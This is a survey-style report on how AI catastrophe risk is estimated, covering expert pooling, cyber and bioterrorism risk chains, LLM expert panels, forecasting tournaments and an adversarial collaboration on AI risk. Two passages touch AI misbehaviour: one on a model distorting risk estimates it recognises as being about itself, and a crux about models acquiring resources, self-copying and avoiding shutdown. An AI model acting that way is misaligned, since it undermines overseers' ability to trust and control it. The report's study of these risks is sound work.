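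The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if all five experts are making noisy estimates of the same thing, and each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. It also has the advantage that if new evidence leads all five to multiply their odds by five, the pooled odds rise by the same factor, which is not generally true of the arithmetic mean. Its weakness is that one extremely low forecast can greatly reduce the pooled figure. If the lowest expert said 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the pooled figure would fall from 1.6% to 0.6%, while the arithmetic mean would hardly change. If anyone said zero, the pooled figure would be zero.

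The median is the safest choice when some people may have misunderstood the question or exaggerated to make a point. But the median would still be 1% if the most worried expert said 90%, even if that expert had good reasons for alarm. When pooling rules give such different results, policymakers need to see the individual answers as well as the pooled figure.

### Breaking a risk into steps

All these methods can produce a probability for a whole catastrophe, but few experts know about every part of one. A virologist may know how hard it is to make a virus but not how many people would want to. Risk modellers therefore divide the path from an AI capability to a harm into steps and ask experts about each step separately.

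Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, do this for cyberattacks. They work at SaferAI, a research organisation, and published the method in December 2025. For a given kind of attack, the expected damage per year is

attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each make five attempts a year, succeed 10% of the time and do $1 million of damage per success, for a total of $50 million a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by half, the total would rise about fivefold, to about $253 million.

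The probability that an attack succeeds can be broken down into the probabilities of its steps. An attacker may have to break in, take control of more machines and then encrypt the victim's files. The chance of completing all the steps is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ, where each p is the probability of completing a step given success at the earlier ones. If several independent routes lead to the same goal, the chance that at least one works is 1 minus the product of their chances of failure.

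The researchers combined types of attacker, target and method into hundreds of possible scenarios and chose nine. They used incident records and case studies to estimate the damage each would cause without AI, then asked specialists to check the figures. To test whether one specialist was really checking, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three.

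Estimating what AI adds was harder. Researchers can measure how AI models do on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, but Murray and colleagues needed experts to relate those scores to the probability of an attack. They showed experts a hacking task from a benchmark and asked them to suppose it was the hardest task an AI model could reliably solve. The experts then estimated how likely a criminal group with access to that model would be to complete a given step of an attack. Repeating the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a curve from benchmark score to probability, so the researchers can update the risk estimate when a better model appears. Completing one risk model could take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

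Nine experts estimated figures for one ransomware scenario, and Murray and colleagues used language models to estimate most of the others. In seven of the nine scenarios, access to the AI models available at the time increased the estimated damage. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and publish them mainly so that critics can say which ones they think are wrong.

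GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance, published a similar model for biological attacks in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025). The model covers only epidemics caused by a single person or very small group. Its chain has six parameters: how many people there are of each type, what share of them could make a virus, whether they would get past the authorities and other practical obstacles, how many would try in a given year, how often an attack would become an epidemic, and how many people the epidemic would kill.

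He compares the present with a future in which AI passes two tests. In the first, a controlled trial, AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. In the second, a panel of specialists judges the AI's attack plans satisfactory. His estimates assume that nobody adds further safeguards.

| | Baseline | AI passes both tests |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with laboratory PhDs who could make a virus | 20% | 40% |
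| Science and engineering graduates who could | 1% | 11% |
| Other people who could | 0.1% | 1% |
| People with the skills to carry out an attack | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Attacks that become epidemics | 20% | 20% |
| Annual chance of such an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The brackets contain Righetti's 90% ranges. The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that he thinks are much less likely to attempt an attack than trained biologists. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and supplied their own figures. Their median estimate of the annual chance rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, close to Righetti's estimates. The reviewers had read his analysis before giving their answers, so their agreement is weaker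 support for his estimates than independent answers would have been.

### How errors multiply

Small errors in the probability of each step compound when the probabilities are multiplied together. If an attack has ten steps and an attacker has an 80% chance of succeeding at each, the chance of completing them all is 11%. If the true figure is 90% per step, the chance is 35%. An error of ten percentage points per step, which most experts would consider minor, changes the result by a factor of about three.

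The size of the combined error depends on whether the individual errors are related. Suppose each of six parameters could be too high or too low by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, some will cancel, and the product will be uncertain by a factor of about 2^√6, or 5.5, in each direction. If they all go the same way, the product will be wrong by a factor of 2⁶, or 64. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) warns that most current models assume independence without good reason. The paper came out of a workshop of 22 experts, and Malcolm Murray, who led the cyber work, is a co-author. AI capabilities tend to improve together, so an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. But modelling these connections is laborious, because five parameters have 10 pairs that might be related, and ten parameters have 45.

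The SaferAI team's simulation deals well with errors shared across one expert's answers. It picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Suppose one expert gives each of three steps a 90% chance of success and another gives each 30%. Their forecasts for the whole chain are 73% and 3%, which average 38%. Averaging their answers at each step first would give 60% three times, or 22% for the chain, and would hide how much the experts disagree. However, the team's models don't account for the fact that more people will probably attempt attacks if they become easier.

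Other simplifications also tend to make the estimates too low. A list of steps includes only the routes somebody thought of. The experts' ranges describe uncertainty about average damage, so the simulations give too little weight to rare, enormous attacks, and Murray and colleagues recommend modelling those separately. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current models provide something closer to a lower bound on the risk. A company can use a lower bound to help decide which safeguard to build first, but not to show that a system is safe enough to release.

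Righetti's estimates are still uncertain. The top of his baseline range is 70 times the bottom, while AI multiplies his central estimate by only seven. The sevenfold increase is probably more trustworthy than either annual probability, though, because some errors change both probabilities by the same factor. If 40% of attacks became epidemics instead of 20%, both would double and the ratio would stay the same.

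### Language models as stand-in experts

Experts who understand both AI and virology, or even AI and hacking, are scarce and expensive. Lorenz and Fritz tested whether language models could replace them. They gave five copies of a model different personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and put them through a Delphi study in which another copy was the facilitator.

Since nobody knows the true probability of most attacks, the researchers first tested the method on something measurable. They showed the panel how several AI agents had performed on hacking benchmarks and asked it to estimate a result they had withheld. Panels built on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two models from 2025, were wrong by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents. The panels did well largely because they knew which agents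 they were judging. When the researchers removed the names, the estimates were little better than noise, or worse.

The researchers then repeated three human elicitations with language models. In one, two human panels estimated how likely criminals were to develop working malware with AI models of varying ability. The panels differed by 16.6 points on average, while GPT-5.1 differed from one of them by only 5. In the ransomware study by Murray and colleagues, the language models came close to the human medians for probabilities but diverged on the number of attackers and attempts. In a study of melting ice sheets, the language models' estimates of sea-level rise by 2050 under strong warming were about half the human estimate. The two models' estimates for 2300 differed by a factor of 2.6.

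One advantage of artificial panels is that researchers can easily question them again. Both models' estimates of ransom payments were oddly low, and their written reasoning showed why. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and the average payment is $550,000. Most of the simulated experts had multiplied the two numbers, although the question was only about victims who pay. Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, ran it again and got estimates much closer to the human ones.

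Artificial panels are much worse at expressing doubt. The ranges that the simulated experts gave for the benchmark results contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. In the ransomware study, the facilitator's feedback reduced the difference between personas running on the same model from 2.4 percentage points to 0.5. The difference between models running the same persona fell only from 4.8 points to 4.4. Five personas on one model are therefore closer to one expert than to five, and comparing models from several companies gives a better idea of the real uncertainty.

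Jackson and colleagues raise the further problem of circularity, because the panels consist of the same kind of AI system whose dangers they are estimating. A more capable model might recognise what the estimates are for and distort them. Some policymakers may also refuse to accept a risk estimate that no human expert will defend.

### Checking a model against reality

There are no past AI catastrophes to test a risk model against, whereas hydrologists can test a flood model against a century of floods. Making the risk model more detailed doesn't make up for the missing data. According to Jackson and colleagues, participants in the workshop worried that adding steps and parameters without better data would only create false precision.

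They preferred to build several simple models with different assumptions and compare the results. For example, two models might give different estimates of the annual damage but both show that screening synthetic DNA orders would reduce it more than any other measure. A government could then act on that ranking. If the rankings also differed, researchers could look for the assumption responsible.

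Researchers can also test individual links in a chain. Righetti's estimate depends on how many more graduates could make a virus with AI's help, which researchers can study in a trial with harmless organisms. Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions for such trials in the cyber domain before anyone runs them, so that a wrong prediction would count against their model. They also predict that once AI models can solve nearly every task in one of their benchmarks, each ransomware group will carry out noticeably more attacks that both steal and encrypt a victim's data. Security firms could detect such a rise but would struggle to prove that AI had caused it.

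## How accurate have human and AI forecasters been?

Nobody can yet score forecasts about the year 2100, but many of the people who make them have also answered questions about the next few years, and some of those questions have resolved. Their answers are a fair test of near-term forecasting, including forecasts of AI progress, but very weak evidence about who is right on catastrophe. Researchers score AI systems the same way, and by some measures the best now forecast about as well as superforecasters.

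### The tournament of 2022

Much of the evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which FRI ran from June to October 2022. In a forecasting tournament, many people forecast the same questions and the organisers score the forecasts for accuracy. This one had 172 questions and 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other large threats.

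The tournament had four stages, in which participants refined their forecasts by working in teams. Each team wrote a summary of its members' main arguments, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that participants could earn money for correctly forecasting nearer events, such as a small pandemic or a limited nuclear exchange, and for writing arguments that persuaded others. Paying for persuasion gives someone who finds decisive evidence a reason to share it, whereas in an ordinary tournament they have a reason to keep it to themselves.

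The medians for AI were far apart.

| Median probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe (over 10% of humanity dies within five years) | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI extinction (fewer than 5,000 people survive) | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' figure is almost six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and eight times theirs for extinction. For catastrophe by 2030, the experts' median was 0.35% and the superforecasters' was 0.01%. The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the two groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did little to bring the groups together. But when FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to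 reduce existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

The experts were not typical of their professions. About 42% had attended a meet-up of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about human extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Commenters on FRI's announcement of the results also pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter suspected that experts willing to spend months debating human extinction with strangers were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. FRI chose the experts on its later panel, LEAP, largely for their professional standing, which may help explain why they gave a median probability of only 5% for nearly the same catastrophe by 2100.

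### Scoring forecasts of the distant future

FRI could not pay participants in 2022 for being right about 2100, so for questions about years after 2030 it used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the basic version, in which organisers randomly assign skilled forecasters to separate teams and each team predicts the other's median forecast. The organisers can score these predictions within days, even if the question is about an engineered pandemic 25 years away.

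The method relies on an argument from game theory. Suppose both teams are careful and cannot communicate with each other. If one team expects the other to study the evidence honestly, it can best predict the other's answer by studying the same evidence and working out what a thoughtful person would conclude. Neither team can then earn more by changing its approach, so honest effort is an equilibrium. There are other equilibria, since the teams could agree in advance to say 1%, or both could pick an obvious round number without doing any work. The organisers therefore have to make collusion impractical and discourage guessing.

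In the 2022 tournament, participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. This let them disagree openly with the group, but their reciprocal scores depended only on their predictions of the others' forecasts. Someone who noticed a danger that everyone else missed could score well only by predicting that the others would miss it, so the score can't be used to detect a mistake that nearly everyone shares. Karger and his co-authors call such measures a "silver standard" and would trust them only where they have been shown to track real outcomes or to make estimates less noisy or biased.

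The participants with the best reciprocal scores were less worried than the rest. Among the top fifth, the median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts, though the top fifth of the AI experts was only five people. These results would support the lower estimates if skill at predicting opinions carried over to predicting extinction. There is some evidence that it carries over to short-range questions, but nobody has been able to test it on long-range ones. Hadshar points out that the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' views. The superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting the views of other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known for years.

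### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved, covering AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, with experts judged on questions in their own fields. The gap between the most and least accurate of these groups was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, with a typical score that would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants.

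Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which favored both rules. A government would be unwise to rely on either rule for warnings, since the no-change rule will miss every new danger, however good its average score.

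Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median may have done slightly better than the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend. Medians help because one person's overestimate cancels another's underestimate, but they can't correct an error that most people make in the same direction, as most did when forecasting AI.

| AI result that occurred | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
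|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The participants overestimated progress in climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did. So the participants' underestimates of AI were not part of a general scepticism about new technology.

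### Four misses or one?

The table seems to be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. One way to measure this is to ask how much more probable each result was on the experts' forecasts than on the superforecasters'. If the four results were independent, the ratios could simply be multiplied:

(21.4 / 9.3) × (25 / 7.2) × (43.5 / 20.1) × (8.6 / 2.3) ≈ 65

That would favour the experts' forecasts by 65 to 1 if the results were independent, but they were not. The same advances in language models raised scores on all three benchmarks and probably helped with the olympiad too. Anyone in 2022 who expected slow progress was likely to underestimate all four results. If the four results count as a single surprise, the evidence favours the experts by about 3 to 1, the typical ratio for one row of the table.

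The best defence of the superforecasters is that they made one wrong assumption about the speed of AI progress, and FRI counted it four times. They did as well as the experts across all 38 questions, where AI was only one of several topics, which fits this explanation. If it is right, they could correct the mistake without changing the rest of their method.

The defence is less reassuring for AI risk, because the speed of progress affects nearly every forecast, as the gap between LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios shows. A forecaster who misjudges only that speed could still be badly wrong about the risk. A run of correct forecasts about AI benchmarks would also be weak evidence, because someone who simply expected fast progress could get them all right.

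### Why a good record cannot settle rare risks

FRI had hoped that accuracy on near-term questions would indicate whose long-range forecasts to trust. It divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, so policymakers cannot yet use the accuracy scores to choose between the estimates of 0.38% and 3%.

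Waiting to see whether the catastrophe happens would not help much either. Imagine that one forecaster gives 0.38% and another gives 3% to each of a set of independent events. Each time an event fails to happen, the first forecaster had given that outcome a probability of 99.62% and the second had given it 97%. The evidence shifts towards the first by a factor of

0.9962 / 0.97 ≈ 1.027

After n events, none of which happens, the factor is 1.027ⁿ. For the evidence to favour the first forecaster by 20 to 1, the number of events has to be

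n = ln 20 / ln(0.9962 / 0.97) ≈ 112

Human survival to 2100 would count as one of these events. Astral Codex Ten's article on the tournament also points out that the people who said 0.4% and the people who said 3% would both have expected to survive. A single catastrophe would shift the evidence towards the 3% forecast by a factor of about eight, enough to cancel 78 non-events, but nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

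Researchers need fewer observations to compare forecasters when the events are more common. Suppose the forecasts are 2% and 20%, as they might be for a certain kind of serious cyberattack within a year. If the event then fails to happen 15 times, the evidence favors the lower forecast by about 20 to 1. Researchers could therefore learn much more about forecasters by asking about smaller incidents that might precede a catastrophe, although someone who forecasts those well could still be wrong about how often they escalate. Karger and colleagues suggest looking for groups of early-warning signs that are each closely related to the distant outcome but only loosely related to one another, because signs that move together add little information.

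People may also find it hard to express very small probabilities consistently. When FRI surveyed the public alongside the tournament, asking about extinction in the form "1 in X" produced estimates about a million times lower than asking for a percentage. One FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity on the institute's announcement, expected a smaller effect on superforecasters and on experts, who mostly had settled views already. Even a much smaller effect could explain the eightfold difference between 0.38% and 3%. To find out, FRI would need to ask superforecasters and experts both versions of the question.

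More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### Forecasts made for 2025

The 2022 forecasters had to predict three years ahead, and they did so before ChatGPT came out. In a later survey, around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

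| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 = human experts' baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, real programming problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
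| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were much better than those from 2022, particularly for RE-Bench and FrontierMath. However, this doesn't show that forecasters in general have learned from their mistakes. AI Digest recruited most of the participants through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They also forecast only a year ahead.

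The largest error on a benchmark was for hacking. Some participants had not looked at the existing trend, and others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny. Even these enthusiasts predicted about half the revenue that the companies achieved, partly because the survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure. Many participants reasoned that revenue would double or triple each year, but tripling the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, which is still far below the outcome.

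The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median participant gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. Scored as a single forecaster, the median participant gets an average Brier score of

(0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49) / 3 ≈ 0.26

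which is slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone by, and a company's rating depends on its policies as well as on what its models can do. But the biggest miss was on weapons, where many participants had doubted that models would soon give non-experts meaningful help.

Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. So in this survey too, near-term results did not show whose long-term view was better. One reason is that two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about what the scores mean, as Epoch notes of the forecasters Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil. The review also found that participants predicted AI's effects in the world less accurately than benchmark scores, perhaps because they had less good data to extrapolate from.

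### AI systems as forecasters

A research team can ask an AI system far more questions than it could afford to ask a human panel. FRI compares AI and human forecasters on ForecastBench, a continuing test with two kinds of question. *Dataset questions* ask whether a published figure, such as a share price or a count of armed clashes, will be higher or lower by some date. *Market questions* come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events. They often require judgement about something with no close precedent.

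AI systems have improved quickly on this test. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, worse than the superforecasters' 0.081. The public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year as models overtook it. The institute's later *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extended the trend and estimated that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

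AI systems probably matched superforecasters a few months sooner, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). In July 2026, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to combine them. It also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which no AI system had done before.

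"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equally good". If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one FRI observed would appear by chance 41% of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure is between 14% and 16%. Those gaps are too small to prove that the superforecasters are still better, but they provide little evidence that the systems have caught up.

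The human forecasts are also old. FRI last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024, so the superforecasters and the AI systems have not answered the same questions. FRI adjusts the scores for the difficulty of the questions, but acknowledges that this becomes less reliable over time. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the AI systems were being compared with people who had stopped taking part two years earlier. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is correct. FRI planned to bring superforecasters back in the autumn of 2026, which should provide a much better test.

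A more serious criticism is that, on market questions, ForecastBench gives each forecaster the current market price, which is already a good forecast. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) checked whether any of the 527 forecasters tested by August 11 had improved on that price. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the price. Dominus found none that had beaten it after correcting for the number of tests, since with so many, some forecasters would seem to beat the price by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A forecaster could therefore have done very well by copying the price, and Cassi's lead over the superforecasters on these questions may be weak evidence of better independent judgement.

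Other claims of parity have weaker support. Researchers sometimes test a model on questions that have already resolved, and the model may find the answer while searching the web. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, describes a system that scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111 in such a test. The system also forecast 64 open markets, too few to distinguish it from the market consensus. The review concluded that nobody had yet tested such claims rigorously enough to rule out leaked answers or chance.

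People and AI systems compete directly in the Metaculus Cup, which the forecasting site Metaculus holds each season with about fifty questions on topics such as elections and wars. In the spring of 2026, people took the first two places and a system from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Luck has a large effect on rankings over fifty questions. Partway through the summer Cup, only four of the spring's top ten, two people and two AI systems, were in the top ten again, and a Preseen entry called Chestnut had fallen to 40th. Scott Alexander, who wrote the article, thought the best people and the best systems were too close to rank. If forced to guess, he would have put the systems slightly ahead in finance and people slightly ahead in everything else.

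### What AI forecasts of AI risk are worth

The Automated AI Risk Outlook, FRI's weekly set of forecasts from AI models, defines a catastrophe in nearly the same way as LEAP and the 2022 tournament did, so its median forecasts are directly comparable with theirs.

| Median probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
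| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The models' medians are very close to those of the AI experts in 2022. The models could have learned the experts' figures from their training data or found them online, so the agreement may not be independent support for the experts. Even if the models reached their forecasts independently, ForecastBench results would provide little evidence about how accurate those forecasts are, because a system can appear on the main leaderboard 50 days after it enters.

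Forecasters are known to be weak on long-range and unusual questions. When Alexander asked two AI forecasting systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, with cryptographic checks on data centres, one gave it a 1% chance and the other 2.2%. Alexander, who supports such a treaty, did not accept the answers, arguing that the systems had proved themselves only on short-range questions about familiar kinds of events. He also admitted that this was the first time their answers had seriously challenged his views. Neither he nor the systems have a record on such questions that could settle the disagreement.

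Policymakers often need answers to causal questions, such as how much a licensing law would reduce the risk of an attack, and conditional forecasts do not provide them. An AI system can give a number if asked directly, but nobody can grade it, because nobody can observe the world both with and without the law. A high place on a forecasting leaderboard does not guarantee that a system's causal estimates are accurate.

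AI progress may be another weak point. Alexander thinks AI specialists have often predicted it better than superforecasters have, and the four misses of 2022 suggest the same. A system that copies the superforecasters' habit of starting from how often things happened in the past could repeat their mistake. FRI's extrapolation of the ForecastBench trend did rather better, although its predicted date for parity was also later than the date when FRI reported it.

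It is also unclear how much better AI forecasters can become. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance plays a large part in those events and good forecasters are already near the limit of accuracy. If the trend on Metaculus as of July 2026 continues, AI systems should be well ahead of the best people by mid-2027. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the improvement will level off at about the human level, and the main benefit of AI forecasters will be their lower cost. Alexander paid $8 for an AI forecast of whether colds would become half as common by 2040. The system read 212 sources in five minutes and produced a probability of 7%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5–10% for the same question.

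## Why do forecasters still disagree after hearing each other out?

After the 2022 tournament, some readers suspected that the superforecasters and AI experts still disagreed so much because they were debating too many other questions to engage properly with each other's arguments. In 2023, FRI tested this and other explanations through an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents investigate their disagreement together.

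### How adversarial collaboration works

In an adversarial collaboration, the two sides agree in advance on the questions, the methods and what would count against each side. A neutral moderator often checks that each side can describe the other's view fairly. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman developed an early version and may have coined the term. Opponents usually run experiments together. For example, *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025) reports two studies, with 6,181 participants in total, that tested competing hypotheses about political ideology and how readily people change their beliefs in response to evidence.

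Agreeing on a test in advance makes it harder for the losing side to explain the result away, but researchers rarely abandon their theories. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked participants in past collaborations whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated, often because each theory held under different conditions. The two sides may also struggle to find a test on which both theories make a prediction. According to *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a study from a collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, they can compromise on a test of something peripheral to the theories.

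FRI adapted the method to forecasts about 2100. It asked opponents to look for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would substantially change someone's estimate of the risk, and concentrated on those that would resolve by 2030.

### FRI's collaboration of 2023

FRI released its full account, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), in March 2024. The journal *Risk Analysis* published an article on the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), in 2025.

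The project had 22 participants. Eleven were sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts), who had all given AI extinction by 2100 a probability below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The other 11, the concerned participants, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, had recommended many of them.

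Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. FRI turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and allotted about an hour to each of four questions.

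The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4–55% |

The concerned group's median forecast was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. Little of this small convergence came from the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public reacted to AI after the release of GPT-4 that spring. Some sceptics raised their forecasts and others lowered them, and the group's mean fell slightly even though its median rose.

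The extreme definition of catastrophe explains only part of the gap. When FRI asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%.

### Did they understand each other?

The groups still disagreed after eight weeks of discussion, which suggests that unfamiliarity with each other's arguments wasn't the cause. In a survey at the end, FRI asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides, and the two groups gave similar lists. Concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and distrusted theories without real examples. Sceptics knew that the concerned participants thought nobody knew how to control a very capable AI system and that competition would make developers careless.

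Rosenberg and colleagues call the evidence against poor engagement as an explanation "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because someone can summarise an argument without grasping why others find it convincing, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. The concerned participants also put in less than half as many hours as the sceptics. But missing information can't easily explain a gap this large, since the sceptics had read the main arguments for concern and questioned AI risk specialists in three seminars.

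### What the groups could learn by 2030

An ideal crux is a question whose answer would end the disagreement. In an example from FRI's report, Alice gives an AI catastrophe a 1% chance and Bob gives it 40%. Both would put the chance at 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and at less than 1% if it did not. They disagree now because Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%, but they will agree almost completely by 2030, whether or not the growth happens.

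FRI found nothing close to this. The best crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could acquire resources, devise ways to copy themselves, and avoid being shut down outside a controlled setting. FRI calculated the effect on all 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. These are the forecasts of the median pair.

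| | Sceptic | Concerned participant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find all three abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe, as of 2023 | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if they find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

FRI combined the pair's forecasts of the finding into a single probability of about 22%, using the geometric mean of odds. The expected gap after the answer is therefore

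0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

The best question resolving by 2030 is therefore expected to narrow the gap of nearly 23 percentage points by about one. FRI, which measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale, puts the reduction at 5.35%. The gap is expected to narrow only if evaluators don't find the abilities, which would make the concerned participant slightly less worried. If they do find them, the gap in percentage points grows.

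The sceptics start from such a low probability that they cannot expect their forecasts to change much. A consistent forecaster's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone at 0.1% can therefore see at most a 10% chance of rising to 1%. The median sceptic would have risen to 1% if evaluators found the three abilities, but gave that finding only a 1% chance.

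Several popular topics were even less useful. The median participant in each group would not have changed their forecast after learning whether US growth had averaged 4% a year or whether the government had required tests before release. FRI did not ask how people would respond to several surprises at once, so near-term events together could explain more of the disagreement than any single question suggests.

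### Why one study may move only one side

The two groups also wanted to know different things. The table gives the median forecasts of catastrophe by 2100, depending on what has happened by 2030. Medians in the same row may come from different people.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: if yes / if no | Concerned: if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median for existential risk from AI reaches 5% | 1% / 0.02% | 28% / 17% |
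| Top superforecasters think technology able to cause extinction is at least 90% likely by 2100 | 0.75% / 0.19% | 25% / 25% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 0.10% / 0.10% | 6% / 32% |
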